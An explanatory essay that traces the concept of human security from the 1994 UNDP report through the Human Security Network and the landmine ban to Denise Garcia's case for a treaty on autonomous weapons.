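# Human security, from the landmine ban to military AI

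## What human security means and which states adopted it

Human security is the view that security policy should protect individual people, not only states. It entered diplomacy in 1994, when the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) made it the theme of its annual report. Over the next few years, Japan, Canada and Norway each built part of their foreign policy on it. Canada counted the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines among the early results of this approach. The political scientist Denise Garcia has since widened the concept into what she calls humanity's security, in arguing against a military race in artificial intelligence.

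Scholars of international relations use the term "referent object" for the thing that a security policy exists to keep safe. For national security, this is the state, with its territory and independence. A ministry working on this basis looks for threats mainly in other states' armies, and it has succeeded if the borders hold. For human security, the referent object is the person, which changes both the threats and the test of success, because borders can hold while the police torture people inside them. Krause (2007), in *Towards a Practical Human Security Agenda*, pointed out that most earlier attempts to broaden the idea of security had not conflicted with the state-centred one. Human security can conflict with it, because states have so often endangered people.

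### The 1994 report

Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani official who advised the head of UNDP, led the work on its *Human Development Report 1994*. His team complained that governments had for too long understood security as defending territory, pursuing national interests abroad or avoiding nuclear war. UNDP's field offices had asked people around the world what made them feel secure. A shoe-mender in Thailand spoke of having enough for the children to eat, and a schoolgirl in Ghana spoke of walking the streets at night without being raped. Of these three respondents, only a pupil in Kuwait, who remembered the Iraqi invasion, raised a matter that a defence ministry would have considered its responsibility.

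UNDP's definition of human security had two parts. People should be safe from chronic threats, such as repression, hunger and disease, and they should also have protection against "sudden and hurtful disruptions" to their everyday lives, at home, at work or in the community. The second part covers even a well-paid worker whose factory closes overnight, which is why UNDP could insist that the idea applied to rich countries too.

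The report also used an older pair of terms, freedom from fear (protection from violence) and freedom from want (protection from poverty, hunger and disease). UNDP traced the pair to the founding of the United Nations in 1945, when the US secretary of state told his government that peace had to be won on both fronts. These terms do not correspond to the distinction between sudden and chronic threats, since repression is chronic but falls under freedom from fear, while sudden job loss falls under freedom from want.

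UNDP then sorted the threats into seven categories:

- Economic security: an assured basic income, which perhaps a quarter of the world's people had.
- Food security: access to food, and not just a sufficient supply. In the Bengal famine of 1943 between two and three million people died, although there was 9% more grain per head than in 1941.
- Health security: safety from illnesses such as tuberculosis, which killed 3.5 million people a year in developing countries.
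- Environmental security: clean water, for example, which about 1.3 billion people in developing countries lacked in 1990.
- Personal security: safety from physical violence, whether it comes from a torturer, a street gang or a husband.
- Community security: the safety of people as members of a group. GDRC's *Human Security*, a short guide to the categories, mentions the protection of indigenous people.
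- Political security: freedom from state repression, such as the jailing of dissidents.

This list is not based on a deep theory. In *Evolution of Thinking and Research on Human and Personal Security 1994-2013*, Gasper and Gómez (2014) suspected that it lasted because its headings often matched the names of existing ministries.

UNDP wanted to use the concept of human security to raise money for development. The Cold War had ended, military spending was falling, and it was not settled who would get the savings, known as the peace dividend. Haq's team wrote for the governments due to meet at the World Summit for Social Development in Copenhagen in March 1995, and told them that the search for security "lies in development, not in arms". UNDP proposed a global human security fund that would draw on the peace dividend, and a compact under which 20 percent of national budgets and 20 percent of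 foreign aid would go to human development. In this light, the wide definition was deliberate, because a minister who wants money to fight hunger can compete with the generals for it if hunger counts as a security problem.

Human security is easy to confuse with three related concepts. Human development, as UNDP uses the term, means widening people's choices, while human security means that people can make those choices safely and expect to still have them tomorrow. Human rights are entitlements that a person can assert against a state, which has a legal duty to honour them. The responsibility to protect is a doctrine under which other states may intervene, with troops as a last resort, when a state fails to protect its people from mass killing or ethnic cleansing.

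### The broad version and the narrow one

The broad version of human security covers both freedom from fear and freedom from want. Japan became its main sponsor, partly because the Asian financial crisis of 1997 had impoverished many people in the region. In 1999 it set up the UN Trust Fund for Human Security, which has paid for projects such as food security for farmers in East Timor and the rebuilding of schools in Kosovo. The narrow version covers only freedom from fear, which means removing violence and the threat of it from people's everyday lives.

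Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister from 1996 to 2000, preferred the narrow version for mostly practical reasons. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Canada's Human Security Agenda*, written in 2000, sets out his ministry's view that wars now took place mainly inside states, that civilians made up as much as 80 percent of the victims, and that fighters on all sides increasingly targeted them. Development policy already addressed poverty, but no equivalent policy covered civilians caught in civil wars, so the ministry meant its agenda to complement development policy, not absorb it.

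What a middle-sized country could achieve also mattered. Canada and Norway were NATO allies of the United States, but Axworthy, Vollebæk and colleagues (2014) recalled in *Human Security at 20* that the two governments wanted room to set their own course, one on which small and middle powers could have some influence. A short list of protections for civilians suited that ambition far better than the abolition of want.

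Axworthy's narrow version of human security was still fairly broad. Howard-Hassmann (2012), in *Human Security*, quotes a list Axworthy drew up in 2001 that includes terrorism, drugs, open borders and infectious diseases. Krause used a stricter definition, limited to the use or threat of violence.

Suppose a village has a malaria epidemic and, between the houses and the river, a minefield left by a civil war. Malaria kills sixty villagers in a season and the mines kill two. On the broad version of human security, both threaten the villagers' security, malaria is much the larger threat, and bed nets are security spending. On the strict narrow version, the mines are a matter of human security, but malaria is a matter of public health, however many people it kills.

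Supporters of the narrow definition still want malaria tackled, but Krause objected to the consequences of labelling such problems security threats. Governments tend to meet security threats with exclusion, soldiers and emergency powers, and he doubted that any of these helps against an epidemic. He made the same complaint about migration into Europe, where talk of threats to identity had got in the way of sensible policy for an ageing workforce. Mines, by contrast, require action that no health ministry can provide, because someone has to clear them and armies have to stop laying them.

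If the minefield blocks the path to the clinic, the mines also contribute to some of the malaria deaths, and it is unclear how the narrow definition of human security classifies those deaths.

### Lysøen and the Human Security Network

Axworthy and his Norwegian counterpart, Knut Vollebæk, met in Ottawa on 3 December 1997, at the end of the Ottawa Process, the negotiations that produced the landmine ban. In May 1998 they met again on the island of Lysøen, near Bergen, and signed the Lysøen Declaration, in which the two governments promised to consult and act together on human security, human rights, humanitarian law, conflict prevention, democracy and the Arctic.

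Accounts differ on whether that document created the Human Security Network, the group of like-minded states that grew up around the partnership. CIPS's *The Human Security Network, Fifteen Years On*, a University of Ottawa account of a 2013 reunion, says it did. Records from the time suggest otherwise. The Canadian Centre for Foreign Policy Development's *Roundtable on Canada-Norway Relations* (1998) covers an October 1998 meeting where officials and campaigners discussed the Declaration. The minutes describe a one-page bilateral agreement and, separately, Canadian efforts to bring in more countries. Government of Canada's *Canada & Norway* also calls the Declaration a bilateral "Partnership for Action". The Network itself dates from a meeting of ministers in Bergen and on Lysøen on 19 and 20 May 1999, which Axworthy and Vollebæk themselves call its constituent meeting.

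Sources disagree about the membership. The chairman's summary of 20 May, published in Peace Magazine's *Handling Human Security* (1999), lists Austria, Canada, Chile, Ireland, Jordan, the Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia, Switzerland and Thailand, with South Africa as an observer. Axworthy and Vollebæk, writing fifteen years later, add Greece and Mali. The CIPS list also includes those two, but adds Costa Rica and omits the Netherlands. A document dated the day the meeting closed is better evidence of who attended than anyone's memory, so ten governments and an observer is the safest count. Greece and Mali probably joined soon afterwards, since the Canadian account from 2000 already mentions more than twelve members.

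The ministers agreed on a ten-point agenda. It began with landmines, small arms and children in armed conflict, then covered humanitarian and human rights law, the planned International Criminal Court, the sexual exploitation of children, attacks on humanitarian workers, conflict prevention and transnational crime. These all fit fairly easily under freedom from fear. The tenth point was that rich countries should give 0.7 percent of their national product in aid, so even the narrow camp included an element of freedom from want.

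The Network's foreign ministers continued to meet every year, and by 2007 Krause counted 14 member states. Diplomats had finished the landmine treaty in 1997 and the treaty creating the International Criminal Court in July 1998, before the Network existed, though participants in its 2013 reunion listed both among its gains. It can fairly claim to have pressed for ratification of the treaties and to have kept the protection of civilians before the Security Council. The participants admitted that its attempt to regulate the small arms trade had failed. They wanted membership to depend on current work rather than on having once joined, which suggests that some members were doing little. The use of drones for targeted killing was first on their list of possible new causes.

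Canada had lost interest by then. Howard-Hassmann dates the decline to 2000, when Axworthy left and ministers from his own party succeeded him. The foreign ministry had put $10 million into a Human Security Program, according to CDFAI (2016), a Canadian foreign policy institute, and the government that came in after the 2006 election cut the funding and stopped using the vocabulary of human security. Much of the doctrine's diplomatic force therefore seems to have depended on Axworthy and his friendship with another minister.

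### Can the idea rank anything?

The best-known criticism came early, when Paris (2001), in *Human Security*, judged the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness". He argued that a useful concept of security would help policymakers with limited budgets decide which goals to put first. But if human security covers every serious harm that can befall a person, it gives no reason to deal with one harm before another. In the village, the broad version counts both malaria and mines as threats but provides no basis for choosing between them.

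Researchers are no better off, because they cannot find out whether poverty makes people insecure if the definition of insecurity already includes poverty.

Paris proposed keeping the term as a label for a branch of security studies, defined by whose security is at stake and what kind of threat they face. Research on military threats to states would stay under national security, and research on any threat to groups or individuals, military or not, would go under human security. The proposal is modest and workable, but it is of no use to a foreign minister because it only classifies research.

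Krause accepted the criticism of the broad version, which he called a shopping list, and took it as a reason to adopt the narrow one. He argued that violence is a coherent subject because controlling it has been the purpose of the modern state since Hobbes. This shortens the list, but it leaves out other harms without showing that they matter less. The Bengal famine is a difficult case for the narrow version because two to three million people died in it and violence was not the cause. Gasper and Gómez similarly argue that in many societies disasters, traffic accidents and tobacco harm far more people than violence or organised crime.

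Owen (2004), in *Human Security*, suggested limiting the term by severity and not by cause. Any sufficiently grave harm would count as a threat to human security, whether it came from landmines or malaria. This avoids the odd result of excluding epidemics and stays close to UNDP's original concern. But someone has to decide where the threshold lies, and the definition doesn't distinguish between the harms above it, so malaria and landmines remain in the same category.

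Gasper and Gómez defend the broad version by arguing that a concept should not rank threats. Threats interact, so any of them can become the worst one in a given place, and a fixed order would often be wrong. They recommend a broad survey to find the most important threats in that place, then close study of those, then another survey. This advice seems right, and such a survey would catch problems like the minefield across the path to the clinic. They also concede much of Paris's point, because the priorities now come from the survey and the concept only guides what to look at.

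Howard-Hassmann worried that the idea of human security could weaken existing human rights. A prisoner has a right not to be tortured, and no government may weigh that right against its other goals. If officials redescribe freedom from torture as one component of human security, alongside jobs and clean water, they may start to treat it as something to provide only when circumstances allow. She thought the narrow version of human security was worth having where it identifies new threats, new victims or new parties with a duty to act, but that the broad version mostly repeats existing rights in a weaker form.

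Her objection conflicts with Paris's. He wanted a concept that would help governments prioritize among harms, but she feared that they would use it to rank some rights above others. Both concerns can be met only if governments use human security to set priorities where the law leaves them a choice, such as which minefield to clear first, and not to reopen questions the law has settled.

### What the General Assembly agreed

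World leaders promised at a UN summit in 2005 to discuss and define human security. The General Assembly did so on 10 September 2012 in *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security of the 2005 World Summit* (2012), better known as resolution 66/290. Jordan introduced the draft on behalf of Japan and the Human Security Network, UN News (2012) reported. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, after Japan, which backed the broad version of human security, and the Network, which had grown out of the narrow one, agreed on a common text.

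The Assembly adopted a broad definition of human security. It agreed that all individuals are entitled to freedom from fear and freedom from want, and that human security gives equal weight to civil, political, economic, social and cultural rights. To reach consensus, states limited the concept in the later clauses. Human security is distinct from the responsibility to protect and involves no threat or use of force and no coercive measures. It respects sovereignty and non-interference, and outside help comes only when a government asks for it. It also places no additional legal obligations on states, so a government that wants to bind others to a rule about weapons still has to negotiate a treaty. UNDP had written about moving from the security of territory to the security of people, but the Assembly agreed that human security "does not replace State security".

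## The landmine ban as the test case

The General Assembly left binding rules to treaty negotiators. By 2012, one treaty with such rules, the 1997 Mine Ban Convention (also called the Ottawa Convention), had been in force for thirteen years. It obliges its members to give up anti-personnel landmines. The convention is a good test of human security because judging mines by their effects on people gives such a different picture from judging them by their usefulness to an army.

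An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive that its victim sets off. Blast mines lie just below the surface and explode underfoot. Fragmentation mines usually stand above ground and throw out metal when somebody walks into a tripwire. Armies used both to hold ground cheaply against infantry. But a mine stays live after the soldiers who laid it leave, and a child's weight can be enough to trigger it.

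### From a military question to a question about victims

During the Cold War, governments mostly discussed mines as a matter of military practice. *Changing History?* (2017), a chapter in Peter Katzenstein and Lucia Seybert's *Protean Power*, traces the early attempts at regulation. Experts whom the Red Cross convened in 1973 concluded that some uses of mines harmed people indiscriminately. Governments met in 1974 and 1976 but disagreed about whether to ban mines or fit them with self-destruct mechanisms. The major powers blamed the harm on guerrillas and badly run armies. Little evidence contradicted them until aid organisations reached the mined areas of Afghanistan and Indochina in the 1980s.

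Surgeons in Red Cross hospitals near those wars also published evidence on mine injuries in medical journals in the early 1990s. A blast mine drives soil, grass and pieces of shoe up into the leg, so the surgeons often had to amputate well above the visible wound and operate several times. Many of their patients were farmers and children, and patients kept arriving after the fighting had moved on.

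In October 1992, six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Its members had survivors tell their stories in public, recruited celebrities, and found retired commanders willing to testify that mines were unreliable and had little strategic value. Their legal argument relied on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which already required attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. Someone who lays a mine can't control whether a soldier or a civilian steps on it. Governments could accept these arguments without knowing the concept of human security, which probably helped the campaign.

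### Why the negotiations left the United Nations

Mines already fell under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty with separate protocols restricting particular weapons. Its mine protocol prohibited indiscriminate use and limited where armies could lay mines, but it had loopholes and few members.

CCW members decide by consensus, adopting a text only if no member objects. This makes the major military powers more likely to accept the result, but it also gives each of them a veto. When members reviewed the mine protocol in 1995 and 1996, many wanted a total ban, but several armed states did not. In May 1996 they settled on tighter restrictions, which required anti-personnel mines to be detectable and those scattered from aircraft or artillery to self-destruct after a time. Farmers in poor countries gained little from this because the old mines already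 in their fields were not detectable and did not self-destruct.

Supporters of a ban could have kept trying in the CCW or moved to the Conference on Disarmament, a 61-member forum in Geneva that also works by consensus. The same governments could have blocked a ban in either forum, so Canada looked for a way to negotiate one without them.

### The Ottawa Process

Canada's foreign ministry had begun to support a ban only recently, despite resistance from the defence ministry. *The Ottawa Process* (Collins 1998) describes how Axworthy's predecessor, André Ouellet, said it was his "personal view" that mines should be banned everywhere. A desk officer faxed the transcript to Mines Action Canada, a coalition of campaigners, who flooded the minister's office with congratulations, although Canada had not yet adopted the policy.

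In October 1996 Canada invited governments that favoured a landmine ban to Ottawa. Seventy-four states came, 24 of them as observers. The other 50, including the United States, Britain and France, signed a declaration calling for a ban at the earliest opportunity. In his closing speech, Axworthy invited everyone back to sign a finished treaty in December 1997, without having cleared this with the other delegations. Campaigners and Red Cross officials gave him a standing ovation, but many diplomats, including some who wanted a ban, thought him reckless. Collins notes that all five permanent members of the Security Council were on record against this route to a treaty, although Britain and France changed their positions in time to sign.

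Canada worked with the Campaign, the Red Cross and a core group of small and middle-sized states. Austria, a member of the core group, wrote the draft treaty and revised it after meetings in Vienna and Bonn. The draft started from a complete ban, so any government that wanted an exception had to argue for it in front of the others. Ninety-seven governments agreed in Brussels in June 1997 to use the Austrian draft as the basis for final negotiations in Oslo that September. Russia attended the process only as an observer, and China stayed away.

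The Oslo rules allowed delegates to adopt a text by a two-thirds majority if they couldn't reach consensus. They never had to vote, but because they could, no single government was able to block the treaty.

The United States joined the talks late and mainly wanted an exception for the mines guarding South Korea against an invasion from the North. It also wanted to keep the self-destructing mines that it packs with anti-tank mines, to delay the main obligations for nine years, and to be able to withdraw when its supreme national interests were at stake. Canada wavered over Korea. Axworthy spoke publicly of "transitional measures", and when an official told Mines Action Canada that he could perhaps understand an exception, its coordinator, Celina Tuttle, replied, "If you're thinking about blinking, you're going to blink!" In the last hours at Oslo, Canada supported giving the Americans more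 time, and Canadian campaigners accused their government of selling out. The other delegations still refused the exceptions, and on 18 September they adopted the treaty without the United States.

On 3 and 4 December, 122 governments signed the Convention in Ottawa. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, six months after the fortieth ratification. Several of the governments behind it soon met again in the Human Security Network.

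*Changing History?* attributes this speed to the end of the Cold War, which made it less risky for small states to defy Washington, and to the low value of mines to the large powers, which therefore did not try very hard to stop the treaty. This explanation should temper any admiration for the diplomacy. The large powers might have resisted a ban much more strongly if they had valued the weapon more.

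### What members have to do

Members of the treaty promise never, under any circumstances, to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear the mined land they control, though other members can grant extensions. Those able to do so must help with the care and rehabilitation of survivors. This last duty goes beyond ordinary arms control because it concerns people the weapon has already hurt, but it receives little money. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), donors earmarked 5% of international mine funding for victims in 2024.

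The Convention's definition of a banned mine depends on what sets the mine off. Russian forces in Ukraine have a directional mine called the MOB that a soldier can fire by remote command or rig to a tripwire. The Convention prohibits the MOB only when it is rigged to a tripwire. It does not prohibit anti-vehicle mines.

Members report on their own compliance every year, and the Campaign's researchers check the reports against public evidence, but no inspectors enforce the treaty. A member that suspects another can ask for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, as Thailand did in July 2025 after mines maimed its soldiers on the Cambodian border. Cambodia denied laying the mines and said they were old. The request did not calm the dispute, and the two armies fought for four days that month.

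### What the numbers show

The Convention's clearest effect has been on stockpiles. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counts 94 members that have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. The Convention deserves most of the credit. Some of those mines were surely obsolete, but governments rarely pay to destroy usable weapons on a timetable unless they have promised to. The exceptions are Greece, which missed its 2008 deadline, and Ukraine, which missed its 2010 deadline.

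More than fifty states once produced anti-personnel mines. As many as forty have stopped, including four that have not joined the treaty (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States). Twelve remain on the Campaign's list of producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be producing mines. The cause of this decline is harder to identify. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, and producers lose customers when most of the world's governments may no longer buy mines.

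Land is also safer than it was, though counts vary. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), an online overview, counts 99 contaminated states in 1999 and 57 in 2024, and says 32 members have finished clearing their known minefields. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the demining charity MAG, counts at least 65 contaminated states and other areas, but includes suspected contamination. Members returned about 1,115 square kilometres to use in 2024, but surveys found that 80% of that land did not need clearing.

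The Campaign found new mine use between mid-2024 and October 2025 by the forces of only four of the 31 states outside the treaty in 2025: Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. This restraint may show that the stigma reaches non-members, as is often argued, but many of the 31 were also not fighting the kind of war in which they would have laid mines. Stigma made no visible difference when a government outside the treaty was fighting for its survival, as Myanmar's was. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the Campaign began reporting in 1999.

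Casualty figures matter most for human security but are the least useful for judging the treaty. Recorded deaths and injuries stood at around 9,000 in 1999, fell below 3,500 in 2013 and rose above 8,500 in 2016, when wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere were at their height. They reached 6,279 in 2024 and at least 6,929 in 2025. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that 1,955 of the people in the latest total died and 4,930 were injured. The researchers presumably could not establish what happened to the other 44. About 84% of the casualties were civilians.

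Syria accounts for about nine-tenths of the worldwide rise in landmine casualties in 2025, based on the figures in The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report. Syria's casualties rose from 1,015 to 1,602 because families returning home after the fall of the Assad government walked into old minefields. Peace can therefore increase casualties for a while. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the 2025 total to new use and production of mines. That is true of Myanmar, which had the most casualties, but it does not explain the increase, since Myanmar's casualties fell from 2,029 to 1,891.

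The totals also include people killed by unexploded shells and bombs, which the Convention doesn't cover. In 2024 factory-made anti-personnel mines accounted for 1,540 casualties, about a quarter of the total, and improvised mines for 2,077. Most improvised mines are laid by armed groups, which can't join a treaty between states. The totals also depend on how casualties are recorded. In June 2026 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025, well under half the number the Monitor's researchers reached by November.

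The best argument that the Convention saved lives rests on the 55 million stockpiled mines that were destroyed before anyone could lay them, but nobody can know how many people they would have killed or injured. Most would probably never have left the warehouses, though a few wars would have been enough to bring some of them out.

### The members that left

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Convention, citing the growing threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April. The withdrawals, the first in the treaty's history, took effect on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. Including Lebanon, which joined recently, the Convention now has 162 members.

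The armed forces had been less keen to withdraw. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, advised against it, saying that mines do little against mechanised infantry and that his forces had "far more efficient and modern weapon systems". Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that there was currently no need to leave. The Finnish Defence Forces had written in 2022 that they did not consider mines a critical capability. The generals may have changed their minds within months, but it seems at least as likely that ministers were weighing other things, such as the signal to Moscow and to their own voters. The four defence ministers asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice" without naming a task that only mines could do. Finland finished an official review in March 2025 but did not publish it.

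Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will produce mines. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* reported in November 2026 that Europe was planning for them again.

Norway also borders Russia, and it has stayed in the Convention. In June 2025 it was one of at least 22 members to express concern about the withdrawals. That year it chaired a working group on a fund to help members clear their land, and in August 2026 it committed 580 million kroner to protecting civilians from mines and other explosive remnants, according to Counter-IED Report. As recently as October 2024, Finland had joined Norway and the other Nordic countries in a statement urging every state to join the Convention.

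Finland has some 1,340 kilometres of border with Russia and plans to defend it with a large conscript army, while Norway's border is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north. Finland also joined the treaty only in 2012, whereas Norway hosted the negotiations and has built part of its diplomatic reputation on the result. Norway therefore has less to gain from leaving and more to lose. Still, its case shows that bordering Russia and belonging to NATO do not by themselves force a government to leave the treaty.

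Ukraine cannot leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. On 18 July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the Convention's operation until its war with Russia ends. Its lawyers cite a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that excuses states from treaty obligations after a fundamental change of circumstances. They argue that Ukraine joined the ban relying on the security assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States gave it in 1994.

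The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that members accepted the ban "under any circumstances", with no reservations, and that they wrote it for war. This seems right. The Campaign's argument that another article of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's defence in wartime is weaker, since that article only leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects treaties. Ukraine would have had a better case under the exit clause that the United States requested at Oslo. The delegates kept the treaty strict by refusing that clause, and 28 years later Ukraine, under invasion, decided to bypass the treaty. Growing evidence, mostly from social media, indicates that Ukrainian forces have used anti-personnel mines, though the scale is unclear. Russia has used at least 13 types of them.

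The United States has never joined the ban, and its policy has changed between administrations. Barack Obama's administration restricted mines in 2014, and Donald Trump's lifted the restrictions in 2020. In June 2022, Joe Biden's administration ruled out producing mines, and ruled out using or exporting them except to defend South Korea. It nevertheless announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024.

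### Did the ban make other weapons respectable?

Some scholars doubt that the Convention was much of a victory, even when governments complied with it. Cooper (2011), in *Humanitarian Arms Control and Processes of Securitization*, argued that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions succeeded because they suited the powerful. After the Cold War, Western governments used humanitarian language to justify their interventions and the new high-technology weapons they fought with. Condemning a few crude weapons fitted that language well. A government could destroy its mines, buy guided bombs and present both as progress. Meanwhile, Cooper argued, governments came to treat the trade in major weapons as less of a security problem, which weakened controls on it.

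Petrova (2018) defended the campaigners in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*. Immanent critique means holding people to standards they already profess. Armies said they spared civilians, so campaigners compared that claim with what mines did, and moved the question from closed military circles into public debate. Petrova accepted that this approach left the laws of war fundamentally unchanged. But she argued that it made human beings the referent object of security, and that the resulting treaties both restrained US policy and damaged its legitimacy.

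Cooper's account of why the ban succeeded does not easily explain why the Oslo delegates banned self-destructing mines along with the rest. If the treaty had mainly benefited states with advanced arsenals, delegates would have exempted these mines, which were expensive but affordable for rich armies. CCW members had favoured them in 1996, and the United States wanted to keep them.

His argument about what the ban left untouched is stronger. Kalniņš, arguing that Latvia should stay in the Convention, said modern firepower could match or exceed the effect of mines. Replacing mines with shells may still benefit villagers, since a shell that explodes on impact can't injure someone in the field ten years later, but it doesn't protect anyone standing where the shell lands. Petrova's claim about restraint is only partly right, because the United States limited its mines for long periods without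 joining the Convention, then sent some to Ukraine when it judged the need great enough.

The withdrawals are a problem for both of them. Five governments with access to NATO's modern weapons decided they wanted landmines back, even though landmines are crude and stigmatized.

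## Denise Garcia's argument against a military AI race

Denise Garcia, a professor at Northeastern University, counts the landmine ban as an early success for human security and wants governments to do something similar for autonomous weapons. In *Stop the emerging AI cold war*, Garcia (2021) described herself as an observer and adviser at United Nations meetings since 2014. She sat on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons from 2017 to 2022 and has been a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for a ban. She is also a commissioner on the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which published its strategic guidance in 2025.

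An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. A drone that searches an area and attacks whatever it recognises as a tank is autonomous, but a guided missile is not if a soldier chose the ship it flies towards. Scholars using similar definitions have disagreed about whether such weapons already exist. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Anderson and Waxman counted missile defences such as Patriot and Iron Dome as existing examples. Garcia used almost the same definition in *Killer Robots* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2015) but wrote that such weapons did not yet exist.

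### How humanitarian treaties come about

In *Humanitarian security regimes*, Garcia (2015) tried to explain where treaties like the landmine ban come from. In international relations, a regime is a set of rules and expectations that governments share in some field. Garcia uses the term "humanitarian security regime" for rules on weapons or conduct that aim to reduce human suffering rather than balance power between states. She would judge such a regime by its effect on people's lives, whereas a treaty that caps two rivals' missiles works if neither gains an advantage.

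Garcia studied the bans on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), and the Arms Trade Treaty (2013), which forbids arms transfers that would be used for genocide or war crimes. She concluded that such regimes depend on three conditions.

Campaigners delegitimise a weapon so that having it embarrasses a government. After Israel fired about four million cluster bomblets into Lebanon in 2006, some governments still argued that better engineering would solve the problem of duds. Researchers then refuted this by showing that the M-85, supposedly the best self-destructing model, failed more often than expected.

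States and non-state bodies also have to work together. A "champion state" leads the effort, as Norway did for cluster munitions, and a core group from several regions forms around it while campaigners and the Red Cross supply evidence. Such a group can also save a treaty when consensus fails. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, Mexico and others took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote on 2 April.

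Finally, governments have to care about their reputation. Garcia noted that Georgia and Russia both tried to hide or deny using cluster bombs in their 2008 war. Both evidently knew that using them looked bad, though the denials did not help the people who were bombed.

Garcia added three features that distinguish these regimes from ordinary arms control. The regimes set goals concerning the effects of weapons on people, depend on an unusual mix of actors with the Red Cross at the centre, and build on existing international humanitarian law. The second feature mostly repeats her earlier condition that actors work jointly.

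A larger weakness is that all three treaties she studied succeeded. She did not look at campaigns that failed, so she could not tell whether her conditions are enough to produce a treaty or merely tend to accompany one. The campaign against killer robots has not produced a treaty, more than a decade after she judged in 2015 that it already met most of her conditions. She did expect the lack of recorded use of such weapons to make its work harder.

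### Humanity's security

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Garcia (2021), in *Warming to a New Definition and Call for Global Action*, proposed widening human security into humanity's security, the idea that the safety of people in one country depends on the safety of people in all others. The General Assembly's 2012 definition of human security left each government responsible for its own people. Garcia adds that a government can't protect them alone. It may vaccinate everyone at home and still face a new variant from a country without vaccines.

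Following the political scientist Nathan Sears, she also wanted to broaden security policy to protect humanity as a whole, including future generations, and the ecosystems people depend on. Under her framework, states would pool their resources, protect future generations and ecosystems, and act preventively on plans that draw on several disciplines.

One of her examples of pooling was the Arctic, where eight states had signed agreements on search and rescue, oil spills and scientific research. She published this in October 2021. Four months later Russia, one of the eight, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so cooperation in the Arctic evidently did not stop it from going to war elsewhere.

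Garcia links pandemics to weapons partly on financial grounds. The world was spending about two trillion dollars a year on its armed forces, while the pandemic cost the world economy ten trillion in 2020 and 2021. In 2019, climate-related disasters displaced 24 million people and armed conflict displaced seven million. These figures are a reason to spend more on prevention, but they aren't evidence that a particular weapon is dangerous. Her claim of mutual dependence is easier to accept for a virus than for a weapon. It holds for autonomous weapons only if the weapons, or wars fought with them, spread.

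### *The AI Military Race*

Garcia applied these ideas to AI in her book *The AI Military Race* (2023). In a book review for *Global Policy*, Stimson Center researcher Allison Pytlak interpreted Garcia's central demand as a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons. Garcia objects to delegating the decision to target and kill, not to all military use of AI.

Common good governance is Garcia's term for joint work by governments and other bodies to create public goods that benefit all peoples. A public good, in the economist's sense, is one that nobody can be shut out of, such as a repaired ozone layer. In Northeastern Global News' *Military AI*, an interview about the book, Garcia said the world needed new public goods of this kind, including common rules on military AI. She expects them to come from what she calls transnational networked cooperation, which has five criteria:

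- Authoritative knowledge: evidence that governments trust, such as the Red Cross surgeons' findings on mine injuries.
- Precautionary frameworks: rules that allow governments to act before they are certain of the harm.
- Epistemic communities: experts with a shared understanding of a problem. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.
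- Transnational advocacy networks: campaigns that work across borders. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had 54 member organisations by April 2015.
- Cooperation to promote urgency: joint efforts to make governments treat the matter as pressing.

Compared with her 2015 model, the list gains precaution and drops reputation.

The last chapter, *A global framework to govern military AI* (Garcia, 2023), combines a norm of peaceful use, a system for assessing risks and taking precautions, and lessons from earlier cooperation on issues such as the oceans, the ozone layer and nuclear testing. The norm of peaceful use includes the treaty and the idea of AI as a global common, a status usually associated with the high seas or outer space. The comparison is strained because nobody owns the high seas, while private companies, as Garcia has since stressed, build and control most of the technology behind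 military AI.

Precaution would change more in practice because, as she explained in her 2015 article, it shifts the burden of proof to those who want to do something dangerous. An army would have to show that an autonomous weapon was safe before fielding it, and campaigners would not have to wait until people had been harmed. She acknowledged that the principle was not yet settled law.

Pytlak praised the book's clear explanations and its inside view of the negotiations, which Garcia had attended. She also found it repetitive in places and thought that readers interested in military AI more broadly might find its focus on weapons limiting. Her approval carries a little less weight because she had served on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

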